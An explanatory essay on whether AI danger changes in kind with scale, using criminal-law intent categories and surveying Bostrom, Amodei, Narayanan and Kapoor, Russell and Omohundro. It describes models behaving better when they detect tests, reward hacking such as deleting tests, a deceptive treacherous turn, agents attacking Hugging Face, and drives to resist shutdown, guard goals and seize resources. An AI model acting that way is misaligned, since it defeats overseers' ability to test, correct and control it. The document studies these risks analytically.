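# Whether the danger of AI systems changes in kind as they grow, and how a system without harmful intent can be a serious risk

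## What scale, a change in kind and intent mean

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. Much of the field concerns large models. A model's behaviour comes from training, in which computers adjust up to billions of numerical settings until the model does well on many examples, rather than from rules written by programmers. Developers have made their models larger year after year and have given them longer and riskier work. Researchers disagree about whether this growth simply increases the danger, as a heavier lorry does more damage in the same crash, or at some point makes it a different kind of danger. They also disagree about the role of motive. Many think an AI system could do very serious harm without hating its makers, as dangerous AIs in films often do.

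Loose vocabulary makes both disputes worse. People use "scale" for several things that do not always change together, and "intent" for several states of mind that criminal lawyers have long distinguished.

### Four meanings of scale

"Scaling" in AI can mean an increase in size, measured by how much computation the training took and how many adjustable settings the finished model has. A developer who trains the next model for just as long on ten times as many chips has scaled in this sense. Scaling can also mean an increase in capability, which is what the system can do. A model that can write a whole accounting program is more capable than one that can only write a spreadsheet formula. A third meaning is how long a system works before a person checks what it has done, which could be the ten seconds it takes to answer a question or a whole weekend. Scale can also mean reach, which is the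 number of copies running and the number of people using them.

Money buys all four, so they tend to rise together, but one can easily grow without the others. A small model in a phone keyboard might have a billion users and only ever suggest the next word, while a laboratory might let only fifty vetted people use its most capable model. A fault in the keyboard model would reach a billion people within a day and waste a second or two of each person's time, whereas a fault in the laboratory's model would reach only fifty people, one of whom may be using it to run a power station. An operator can also increase the amount of unsupervised work without changing the model, just by removing the step at which a person approves each action.

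Reach deserves more attention than it usually gets. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues remark that automating what people can already do, and running it at far greater scale and speed, could produce results qualitatively beyond what people accomplish. If so, running more copies of a system could by itself change the kind of danger, even if the system became no more capable.

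A system can also become dangerous without growing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2022 experiment with a system for designing new medicines. Without changing the system's size, the researchers altered it to reward toxicity instead of penalising it, and within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

### Three tests for a change in kind

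A change in degree means more of the same harm. Engineered pandemics are an example. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens, and they treat the chance of a catastrophe as proportional to that number. If AI assistants gave a hundred times as many people the skills, the risk would rise a hundredfold. Even so large an increase would, on this reasoning, be a change in degree, because more people would be able to cause the same harm in the same way.

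A change in kind has to meet at least one of three tests.

The *jump test* is whether a measured quantity changes suddenly at some threshold. Water gets steadily hotter between 20 and 90 degrees, then boils at 100. An AI equivalent would be a task on which five successive sizes of model score close to zero and the sixth scores 80 per cent. The result depends on what the quantity is plotted against. Shah and colleagues assume approximate continuity, meaning no large jumps in general capability so long as inputs such as computation and research effort rise gradually. They don't assume this for calendar time, because they find it plausible that AI systems will speed up AI research. Progress that is smooth when plotted against computation could therefore look abrupt when plotted against time.

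The *new-route test* is met if systems above some point can cause harm in a way that systems below it cannot. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its reader, but it can cause damage in the world only if a person decides to act on the text. Once a company connects the same model to its servers, the model can delete the customer records without anyone deciding to act on its output.

The *safeguard test* is whether a protection that used to work has stopped working. Suppose an engineer checks every bridge design that a model produces. The check works as long as the engineer understands bridges better than the model and has time to read the designs. Shah and colleagues expect such supervision to get harder as the gap in ability between system and overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI in the oversight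 instead of relying on people alone.

A system can meet one of these tests and fail the others. In the bridge case, the model's ability may grow smoothly and its designs may have the same faults that bridges have always had, but the review still fails once the engineer can no longer follow the calculations. In the case of the company's server, a new route to harm has opened, but an old safeguard, the nightly backup, works as well as ever. A sudden leap in a model's chess rating meets the jump test but harms nobody. Even strong evidence that abilities grow smoothly therefore does not settle whether reviewers will keep up. Shah and colleagues expect no large jump in capability, but they do expect human oversight to become inadequate.

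Two of the tests also depend on people as much as on the model. A better-trained engineer delays the point of failure, and the model gained a route to the customer records because someone connected it.

### Intent as a ladder

American criminal law divides intent into levels. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code of 1962, a template for state legislatures, lists four states of mind: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Most US states use this classification, as Stephanie Middleton, the institute's deputy director, wrote in The ALI Adviser. A driver who kills somebody may have acted with any of the four.

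Purpose, the top level, requires the result to be the person's "conscious object". In *Borden v. United States*, a 2021 Supreme Court case whose text is on FindLaw, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he loathes, wanting to hit him. Knowledge requires only awareness that the result is practically certain. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in his path and keeps driving, though he would have preferred a clear road. In a passage that appears in The ALI Adviser's *U.S. Supreme Court Cites Model Penal Code*, Kagan wrote that a person who is aware of the near-certain result acts knowingly "whatever his affirmative desire".

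A reckless person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting in the same case, imagined a man who drives at 80 miles per hour through a neighbourhood and runs over a child. The man did not mean to hit her and did not know that he would. In Kavanaugh's version she survives, paralysed, but suppose that she dies. A negligent person should have been aware of the risk but was not, according to Laroche's summary of the case in *No sentencing enhancements for recklessness convictions under federal Armed Career Criminal Act*. A driver is negligent if his brakes have been grinding for months, it has never occurred to him that they might fail, and they fail at a crossing.

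All four cases end in a death, but the grade of the crime depends on blame. Under the homicide provisions in *MPC Article 210 (Criminal Homicide)*, from H2O's online library of legal casebooks, the man who hated his neighbour and the getaway driver are guilty of murder. The speeding driver is guilty of manslaughter, or of murder if the circumstances show extreme indifference to human life, and the driver with the bad brakes is guilty of negligent homicide. A careful driver with sound brakes who hit a child running out from behind a van would cause the same harm but commit no crime.

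The getaway driver is the most instructive of these examples for AI. The pedestrian's death is neither his goal nor a means to it, since an empty road would have made his escape easier. In the definitions accompanying section 2.02 in UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code*, "intentionally" means purposely, so in the Code's terms he has committed murder without killing intentionally. It makes sense to define "harmful intent" just as narrowly for AI systems, so that it covers only behaviour aimed at harming people, either as an end or as a chosen means. Harm that a system causes while pursuing something else is then a side effect, whether or not the system could foresee it. Grave harm without harmful intent can therefore fall under three of the Code's four levels of culpability.

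Malice means ill will, or wanting the harm for its own sake, and it is distinct from purpose. A hired killer acts with purpose but may feel nothing about the victim. The drafters of the Code wanted legislatures to give up words like "maliciously", which, according to H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, have no fixed meaning. English law, for example, traditionally calls the mental element of murder "malice aforethought", although the offence requires neither malice nor premeditation. Proof that an AI system bears nobody any malice would therefore rule out only some cases of acting with purpose.

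### Using these words for machines

An obvious objection to applying the Code's definitions to AI systems is that they refer to a *conscious* object and to *consciously* disregarding a risk. Whether any AI system is conscious is an open question. The Code also defines an act as a bodily movement. No court could apply section 2.02 as it stands to a computer program.

The part of intent that applies to AI systems is the relation between a system's behaviour and information about harm. When chess players say that a program is after the queen, they mean that its attack will follow the queen if the queen moves. Anyone can check this by moving the queen, without knowing whether the program feels anything.

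The same sort of check works for each rung, and is easiest to see with an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to pursue a task over many steps with little human intervention. Suppose a hospital sets an agent to cut its computing bill. The agent shuts down a server that feeds the monitors on a ward, and a patient dies.

| Rung | What investigators find in the logs | What happens when they rerun the case with one fact changed |
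|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The steps lead towards cutting off the monitors | With that server locked, the agent finds another way to cut them off, even though this saves no money |
| Knowledge | The agent's plan contains the line that the monitors will go dark | With the same saving on offer elsewhere, the agent takes it and ignores the monitors |
| Recklessness | The plan contains the line that some servers may serve wards, and no check follows | With proof that this server feeds a ward, the agent leaves it running |
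| Negligence | The label "ward monitors" was one click away and the agent never opened it | With the label in plain view, the agent leaves the server running |

The right-hand column is the better evidence because a rerun tests the behaviour directly, while the text a model writes before it acts may not faithfully record what produced the action.

Lawyers already use mental-state words for things that have no feelings. Under the Code, a "person" can, where relevant, be a corporation, and people can say that a car company knew about a defect without claiming anything about the company's inner life. The comparison with AI systems is imperfect, because a company has employees whose minds a court can examine.

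Writers on AI also use the words broadly. Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" in a sense they admit is very expansive. It includes a bias that a model has learned as a sort of instinct, and cases where training has led a model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. Neither would count as awareness of near-certain harm under section 2.02. The difference matters more now that some legislators have used the legal terms in AI statutes.

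### Misuse, misalignment and reward hacking

*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and uses an AI system to cause, as when a hacker uses a model to help attack critical infrastructure.

*Misalignment* means that a system pursues goals or acts in ways that its developers did not intend, because of something in the system or its training. For example, a model rewarded in training for users' approval may learn to flatter them. Shah and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for cases where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers it knows are wrong, but which survive human scrutiny.

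*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. For example, a coding agent asked to make a program pass its tests might delete the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues use the related term "proxy gaming" for pursuing a flawed objective to an extreme.

Shah and colleagues treat mistakes, where a system does harm without knowing that it will, as a separate category. Their example is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They argue that when there is no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and they judge severe harm from mistakes significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. This is a serious reason to worry less about harm that nobody intends,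 but it applies to only some of that harm. They define a mistake as a *short* sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, which may leave out an agent that works for days. They also define "knowingly" broadly, so many cases without harmful intent count as misalignment, which they consider one of the two main dangers. Finally, they set aside structural risks, where harm results from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, and changing any single one of them would not have prevented it.

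### Two questions, and the evidence for answering them

Do larger and more capable AI systems pose a different kind of danger, or only more of the same? Anyone answering has to say what they mean by scale and what test they use for a change in kind. A second question is how people should describe and judge a system that could cause very serious harm although nothing in it aims at harm.

The questions are linked because growth in capability can change what a system knows about the harm it causes without changing its aims. A weak agent told to save money shuts down the hospital server because it cannot work out what the server does. A stronger agent with the same instruction may work it out and shut the server down anyway. The stronger agent then acts knowingly, where the weak one was at most negligent, but neither intends to harm the patient.

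Theoretical arguments can cover systems that nobody has built yet, but their conclusions depend on their assumptions. Experimenters can vary one thing at a time and repeat the result, usually in artificial settings. Developers publish risk assessments of their own models, which they know better than any outsider does but also want to sell. Recorded incidents, including those of 2026, show what agents have done in real systems, but not what a smaller or better-supervised model would have done in the same situation. Researchers and governments have defined what counts as serious harm, but their definitions don't indicate how likely it is. There will inevitably be little recorded evidence about the worst harms. Shah and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma" because developers have to prepare for such harms before there is clear evidence of the capabilities that would cause them.

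## Theoretical arguments that danger changes in kind, and the case against

People who expect the danger to change in kind argue from analogies with other sciences and from premises about how stronger systems would behave. Their critics also use analogies, mostly with electricity, the internet and other technologies that took decades to spread.

### More is different

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a qualitative change that people who knew only the small case would not have expected. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt applied the idea to AI in a 2022 series of posts, *More Is Different for AI*.

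A little uranium does nothing special, but enough of it, packed densely, starts a nuclear reaction. Ten thousand cars might get down a highway in 15 minutes, while 20,000 could take over an hour. In a small population nearly everyone has to farm or hunt, whereas a large and dense one can support smiths and architects. The change is abrupt in uranium and gradual in the division of labour. Steinhardt uses "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from a quantitative increase, and keeps "phase transition" for the sharp ones. His argument about AI runs roughly as follows:

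1. In many sciences, large increases in quantity have brought changes in quality.
2. Machine learning has already changed in this way several times.
3. Developers will go on making their systems larger.
4. Future systems will therefore probably have abilities, and ways of failing, that no present system has.

He offers four historical cases to support the claim about machine learning. One is cheap storage, which helped make statistical translation practical. A scientist proposed the method in 1949, but IBM published its first statistical translation model only in 1988, after training it on 2.87 million sentences. In 2021 dollars, a gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990. Another case is the rise of deep neural networks, which usually do worse than simpler methods when data and computation are scarce and much better when both are plentiful.

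The two more recent cases look more abrupt. Large language models turned out to be able to learn a task from a few examples in the user's request, an ability called few-shot learning, although nobody had trained them to do so. Among versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, translation scores rose from 5 to 25 on a standard scale as the number of adjustable settings grew from 100 million to 400 million. In the second case, from 2021, researchers trained small networks on artificial mathematical problems. After 1,000 training steps, the networks solved every practice problem but almost no new ones. At around 100,000 steps, their accuracy on new problems suddenly began to rise, and by a million steps it was nearly perfect.

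Four hand-picked cases are weak evidence for a general rule. Steinhardt dates them to about 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021 and infers that trends will break more and more often, but he admits that recent examples may have come to mind more easily. He relies about as heavily on how common emergence is in biology and physics. Those examples are also selected, because they leave out cases where a larger quantity brings no new kind of behavior, such as a bigger heap of sand. It would take measurement to tell whether the sharp cases are real jumps or come from the way people score the tests.

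New abilities are not always dangerous. Learning to translate from a few examples, for instance, threatens nobody. The argument therefore also needs the premise that some new abilities will open routes to harm or defeat safeguards before people can respond. Steinhardt accepts this premise. He expects some important failures to be absent from every existing system and thinks they could appear too quickly for anyone to wait and see. But only one of his machine learning examples concerns bad behaviour, a 2021 finding by Pan and colleagues that reward hacking sometimes begins abruptly as models grow. He also believes that well-chosen experiments on present systems can reveal a great deal about future ones.

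The argument therefore meets the jump test for some abilities, but when applied to danger it meets none of the three tests without the extra premise. It does give developers a reason to expect surprises, which is a concern because engineers cannot write a check for a failure that nobody has imagined.

### The treacherous turn

A more direct argument is based on how strong the system is relative to the people who test and correct it. The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagined an AI whose goals conflict with those of its makers. While it is weak, it does best by cooperating, because its makers would otherwise correct it or switch it off. Once it is too strong for them to stop, it no longer has a reason to cooperate and acts against them without warning. He called this the treacherous turn.

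1. Developers judge a system by how it behaves while they can still correct it.
2. A capable system with goals that they would reject has a reason to behave well during that time.
3. Above some level of strength, the system could prevent them from correcting it.
4. Good behaviour below that level is therefore weak evidence about behaviour above it, and the developers may get no second attempt.

A simple probability calculation supports the point about evidence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a new model has goals it should not have. If a model with such goals would fail the tests 80 per cent of the time, and a sound model would always pass, a pass cuts the chance to about 2 per cent. But if the model with bad goals can recognise a test and pass every time, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many tests of the same sort the developer runs.

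Some models can already recognise tests. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reports that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised during some of its pre-release evaluations that it was being tested. He also reports that when Anthropic's researchers altered the inner workings of a test model to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse. Training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that looked like tests, so neither finding shows that a model was waiting for a chance to misbehave. Whatever the cause, good test results may not tell a developer how a model will behave outside tests.

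The weakest premise is that there is a "level" at all, because strength comes in degrees. Under the usual chess rating formula, a player can expect to score about 24 per cent against an opponent rated 200 points higher, 50 per cent against an equal, and about 76 per cent against an opponent rated 200 points lower, with no jump at equality. If AI systems and their overseers met in thousands of small contests, people would see the odds shifting. Bostrom's scenario needs a system that waits until its odds are good and then stakes everything on one contest. An impatient or clumsy system would try too early and get caught, and developers will presumably build many clumsy systems before they build one that can wait.

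A weaker version of the argument doesn't assume that the system is patient or deceitful. Suppose a power company tests an agent on one substation for a year and then gives it the whole grid. Nobody has seen how the agent behaves when it controls a grid, because it was never tested on one. The agent has hidden nothing, but its first serious mistake could black out a region before an engineer can step in. The chess objection doesn't apply to this version, which depends on how much control the company hands over rather than on a contest.

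Both versions meet the safeguard test, and neither needs a jump in ability.

### Many copies

One argument for a change in kind is based on the number of systems running at once. Amodei points out that the hardware used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it. He expects each copy of a sufficiently powerful model to absorb information and act at 10 to 100 times human speed, and to be able to work alone or with other copies. A large, coordinated group that shares what its members learn can do things that no member could do alone. A population of AI systems might therefore be dangerous even if any one of them would be easy to contain.

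Amodei calls this population a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world around 2027. He thinks a competent security official might call them the most serious threat in a century.

A million copies working at ten times human speed would get through about 27,000 years of one person's work in a day. But much work cannot be split among them. If a tenth of a project consists of waiting for cells to grow or for a court to rule, no number of copies can finish it in less than a tenth of the original time. Amodei acknowledges that the physical world or slow software may hold the copies back. The number of copies should matter most where the work is digital and divides easily, as in searching thousands of programs for security flaws. The copies would also have to coordinate, as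 hundreds of OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

Amodei doubts that the good systems in a large population would catch the bad ones, because AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere, and many products may derive from a handful of underlying models. If one reviewer misses a dangerous flaw one time in a hundred, two independent reviewers will both miss it one time in 10,000. But two copies of the same model may well have the same blind spot, in which case both will still miss it one time in a hundred.

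The argument meets the new-route test if the copies can do together what none could do alone. It also meets the safeguard test if their errors coincide, because independent checking then no longer works. It doesn't meet the jump test, because operators add copies gradually and can stop paying for them.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the fullest case against all this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal but did so over decades and under human direction. They reason like this:

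1. AI helps or harms people mainly when somebody puts it to use, rather than when a developer builds it.
2. Organisations adopt new technology slowly, and most slowly where mistakes are expensive.
3. Having an ability is different from having the power to use it, and people decide how much power a system gets.
4. People will therefore have time to adapt and can stay in control, even if abilities grow very quickly.

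History supports the claim that adoption is slow. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Adopters had good reason to be cautious. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, had as one of its inputs whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. It looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

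Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about safety rests mainly on the distinction between ability and power. A model that could run a bank's trading desk cannot lose the bank's money until somebody gives it access to an account. On this basis, *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) rejects the idea of a critical point beyond which humanity cannot stay in control. They prefer audits, monitoring, automatic cut-outs, access to no more than the task requires, and reversible actions. They do not want a person to approve every action, because they expect that person to start approving without checking or the company to lose out to a less careful rival. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) adds that control without alignment, meaning control that does not depend on the system having the right goals, "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

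Narayanan and Kapoor also object that Bostrom's treacherous turn assumes the overseers' abilities stay the same while the system improves, when real overseers can use AI too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people working with its help.

If they are right, the danger meets neither the jump test nor the safeguard test. New routes to harm would appear only where people create them, and people could do so gradually.

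This argument is persuasive about jobs and economic growth. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepts that part of the case but rejects the part about risk, partly because AI develops dangerous abilities that surprise even its makers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use an AI system against a hospital on the day the system is released, even though the hospital may take ten years to adopt one.

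So Kapoor and Narayanan's case on misuse depends on whether new abilities help attackers or defenders more. They point to fuzzers, programs that look for flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed unaided people for years, and defenders benefited because they had better access to their own systems. But early computer worms and viruses completely upset the balance for a time, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI might do this again, putting schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and they complain that governments have invested too little in resilience. A period in which the old defences fail is a change in kind by the safeguard test, even if better defences follow.

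Slow adoption also offers little protection inside the companies that build AI, because a developer can use a new model internally before any customer has heard of it. Amodei writes that AI already produces much of Anthropic's code and that the current generation of models may be one or two years from building the next one by itself. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also believes such a system could arrive within two years. In *Import AI 458* (2026), he compares it to a 3D printer that prints its own finer print head without outside help, a class of technology that has never existed.

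Narayanan and Kapoor take self-improvement seriously enough to want early-warning systems for it. They concede that they could be wrong about its limits, in which case it might have some abrupt effects. In their September 2025 guide, they were more confident, saying that the field was nowhere close to self-improvement and that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. The point about bottlenecks seems right for software sold to hospitals, which will still want trials. It is less convincing for a model that already has access to its developer's servers, where it could act and make mistakes without anyone's permission.

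Their faith in commercial incentives has a similar limit. They observe that, of the four self-driving car companies they compare, Waymo has the strongest safety record and has done best, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Regulators and customers could punish those companies because the accidents were small enough to learn from. If an accident destroyed a country's power grid, any lesson for the operator would come too late to be useful.

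### Physical checkpoints

Extinction is the extreme case of a danger that differs in kind, and Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues asked in the magazine *Noema* in 2023 what an AI system would physically have to do to cause it. They argue from biology that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting and over-consumption, or by changing the environment, and that its ability to do so does not depend on being more intelligent. The spread of plants, for example, probably helped to kill off three quarters of all species in the Late Devonian.

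None of these fits present AI. People supply AI systems with energy, chips and buildings, so a system that killed its suppliers would shut itself down. To survive without people, it would need automated mines, shipping, power stations, chip factories and data centres, and the links between them. To hunt people, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. Each would take years of visible work, and Richards and colleagues regard each as a point where people could intervene. They consider extinction possible but very unlikely, and think warnings would precede it.

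This demand is useful because anyone who predicts extinction must then explain how the system gets from a data centre to the rest of the world. Amodei replies that AI could take over existing machines such as self-driving cars, or speed up the development of robots, and that people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. Richards and colleagues see the problem of manipulation and recommend teaching people to resist it, much as companies train staff to spot fraudulent emails, but such training is a much weaker barrier than the lack of robots that can run a copper mine.

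Their point about dependence also applies only to a system that plans for its own future. An agent trying to finish a task by Friday has no reason to care whether anyone maintains its power supply months later. An AI would have to pass the checkpoints to cause extinction, but not to cause a lesser disaster. Richards and colleagues themselves say that flawed and not very intelligent AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example through a fault in an automated nuclear strike system.

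On the three tests, they accept that a fully automated economy would open a new route to harm, but deny that anyone could reach one without noticing.

### Amodei's middle position

Amodei agrees with the gradualists that AI's cognitive abilities increase smoothly, even as the public swings between excitement and disappointment. But like Bostrom, he sees danger in crossing a threshold. He thinks hidden flaws from training are particularly likely to show once systems become more powerful than people, because the range of things they can do, including deceiving people, then expands radically.

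He rejects the view that training AI to obey prevents it from doing anything dangerous unprompted. He also rejects the argument that, because power helps with almost any goal, training must produce systems that seize it. He thinks its proponents mistake a vague story about incentives for a proof and assume that models single-mindedly pursue one goal, when real models pick up a range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He makes a more modest claim, that training produces many strange behaviours, that a fraction of these will be coherent and persistent, and that a fraction of those will be destructive. For example, a model might take a moral idea to a destructive extreme, or conclude that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players.

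The size of the risk depends largely on those fractions, and Amodei doesn't give them. If one model in a hundred developed a persistent strange goal, and one such goal in a thousand were destructive, the risk would be one in 100,000 per model. If the fractions were one in five and one in ten, it would be one in 50. His argument justifies looking for the problem, but it gives no way to determine which estimate is closer to the truth. The threshold is also imprecise, since models overtake people at different tasks in different years.

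Amodei's argument about misuse is sharper. Hendrycks and colleagues treated the risk of an engineered pandemic as proportional to the number of people able to cause one, but Amodei observes that ability and motive rarely go together. Somebody with a doctorate in virology usually has a career and a lot to lose, while an angry loner who wants to kill at random usually can't make a virus. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million of 30,000 trained people would attempt an attack, but one in 100,000 of the general public would. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million, that number would rise a hundredfold, but the expected number of attackers would rise about a thousandfold. AI would have removed a safeguard that no developer designed, the incompetence of people who want to do harm.

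Amodei nevertheless thinks the odds are good if people act carefully. Anthropic trains Claude on a written set of principles, monitors its use, and studies its internal workings for signs of deception that its behaviour might not reveal. If that last method works, it would fix the safeguard that Bostrom expected to fail, because the developer would no longer depend on how the system behaves in a test.

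### Where the predictions part

Unlike their opponents, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple computer tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who disputes six of their theses in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, sees no reason why evolution should have brought human forecasting close to the best possible. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI should be compared with people who have polls and computers, and that much of what those people fail to predict is chance. They also expect slow economic effects even after a technical breakthrough, and said in 2025 that the world would look much the same in 2027. Richards and colleagues would add that people will see supply chains running without human help before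 extinction becomes a realistic threat.

Those who expect a change in kind predict failures that no earlier model showed, even in small form. If the argument about copies is right, the same fault should appear in several companies' products at once. If Bostrom's argument is right, more capable models should behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, and the gap between their watched and unwatched behavior should widen as they get better at telling when they are being watched. Clark's two-year forecast ends in May 2028.

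Bostrom and the gradualists both predict a long run of clean test results, so seeing one would not show who is right. Early, clumsy attempts at deception would be more informative, because they would count against a turn that comes without warning and would also show that some systems had acquired goals they had reason to hide.

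## Theoretical arguments that serious harm needs no hostile system

Bostrom's treacherous turn requires a system that hides its goals until it is strong enough to win. Other theorists have described how AI could cause serious harm without concealment and, at least at first, without hostility. A system may pursue a harmless-sounding goal and damage whatever the goal leaves out. Small faults may combine in ways nobody foresaw. Many systems may each do roughly what their owners want and still produce a result that hardly anyone would have chosen.

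### What the objective leaves out

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, raised the problem of indifference when the best learning machines played checkers. Wiener (1960) reported in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He imagined a bottle factory run for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupt, with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day control the weapons in a "push-button war". They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

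Wiener compared such machines to the magic in fairy tales, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that people who cannot step in once a machine has started need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The danger he described arises only when the purpose is wrong and nobody can correct it in time. For example, a weekly stock check would have saved the bottle manufacturer even though the purpose was wrong.

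Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has explained why a wrong purpose can do so much damage. If a system maximises an objective that depends on only some of the things it controls, it will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care a great deal about one of those things.

Suppose an AI system divides 100 units of water a day between farms and the river it comes from, with the instruction to maximise farm income. If the farms get *x* units they earn 1,000 × √*x* pounds, so each extra unit earns a little less than the one before. With 90 units the farms earn £9,487, and the other ten keep the river alive. With all 100 they earn £10,000. The system therefore sends all the water to the farms, which raises their income by about 5 per cent and dries up the river. It does this without any aim of harming the fish, because its objective doesn't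 include them and farm income is highest when they get no water.

One repair is to require that at least ten units stay in the river each day. But more water evaporates when crops are watered at midday, so the system leaves all ten units in the river around noon, and the bed is dry by evening. Another repair is to give the river some weight in the objective, such as by adding 100 × √*y*, where *y* is the water left in the river. The best split then leaves about one unit in the river. If the fish need five, they die unless the designer raises the weight from 100 to about 230. Both repairs work only if the designer knows what the river needs.

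Russell is right to claim only that extreme values "often" appear. They appear when each small increase in something helps the objective. If the fields became waterlogged above 80 units, the system would leave 20 in the river without being told to.

Limiting the goal may not be enough to prevent this. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) retells one version of Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, in which an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. The AI makes them, then keeps recounting them because it can never be completely certain of the total. Each recount makes success very slightly more likely, so the AI eventually converts the solar system into equipment for counting paperclips.

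### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

The river system damages only what it already controls. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that a sufficiently capable system would also have reasons to extend its control. He called the resulting tendencies "drives" and expected them to appear unless designers explicitly counteracted them. His example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess.

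1. The robot chooses whichever action it expects to lead to the most good chess.
2. It plays no chess while switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off.
3. It would play less chess if its owner changed its goal, so it has a reason to protect the goal.
4. Better algorithms would improve all its future games, so it has a reason to rewrite itself.
5. Money, energy and computers would let it play more and better chess, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever owns them now.

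Only the first step has to be programmed, and the rest follows once the robot understands enough about the world. The third step has exceptions. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), the robot resists an owner who wants it to play checkers as well, but a system that became very poor might accept payment to change its goals and promote a marketer's products. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro said the chess robot would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that very clever adults fought the reasoning even though his nine-year-old nephew could follow it.

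Bostrom generalised the idea in 2012. Some *instrumental goals*, such as getting resources or staying switched on, help with so many final goals that many intelligent systems are likely to pursue them. Philosophers call this claim instrumental convergence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a theorem-proving system, which could spend money on research assistants or computers to search for proofs. They add that the claim covers many goals but not all, since money is no use to a system whose goal is to do nothing.

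Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, wrote in 2008 that an AI neither hates nor loves you, but you are made of "atoms which it can use for something else". His colleague Nate Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that a superintelligent system that cared nothing for people would take the energy in sunlight and in living things, and people would freeze or burn. It would also have a reason to remove people, he says, because they had already built one superintelligence and might build another that could threaten it.

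Those two reasons fall under different levels of culpability in the Model Penal Code. When the system takes the sunlight, the deaths are a side effect that it can foresee, as the pedestrian's death was for the getaway driver. When it kills people to stop them from building a rival, it has chosen harm as a means, and that counts as harmful intent even though its final goal doesn't mention people. A system can therefore start with a harmless goal and end up aiming at harm, as in Russell's best-known illustration, which Thorstad (2026) quotes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A superintelligent system has to find a cure for cancer as fast as possible, so it gives tumours to every living person to run medical trials on them.

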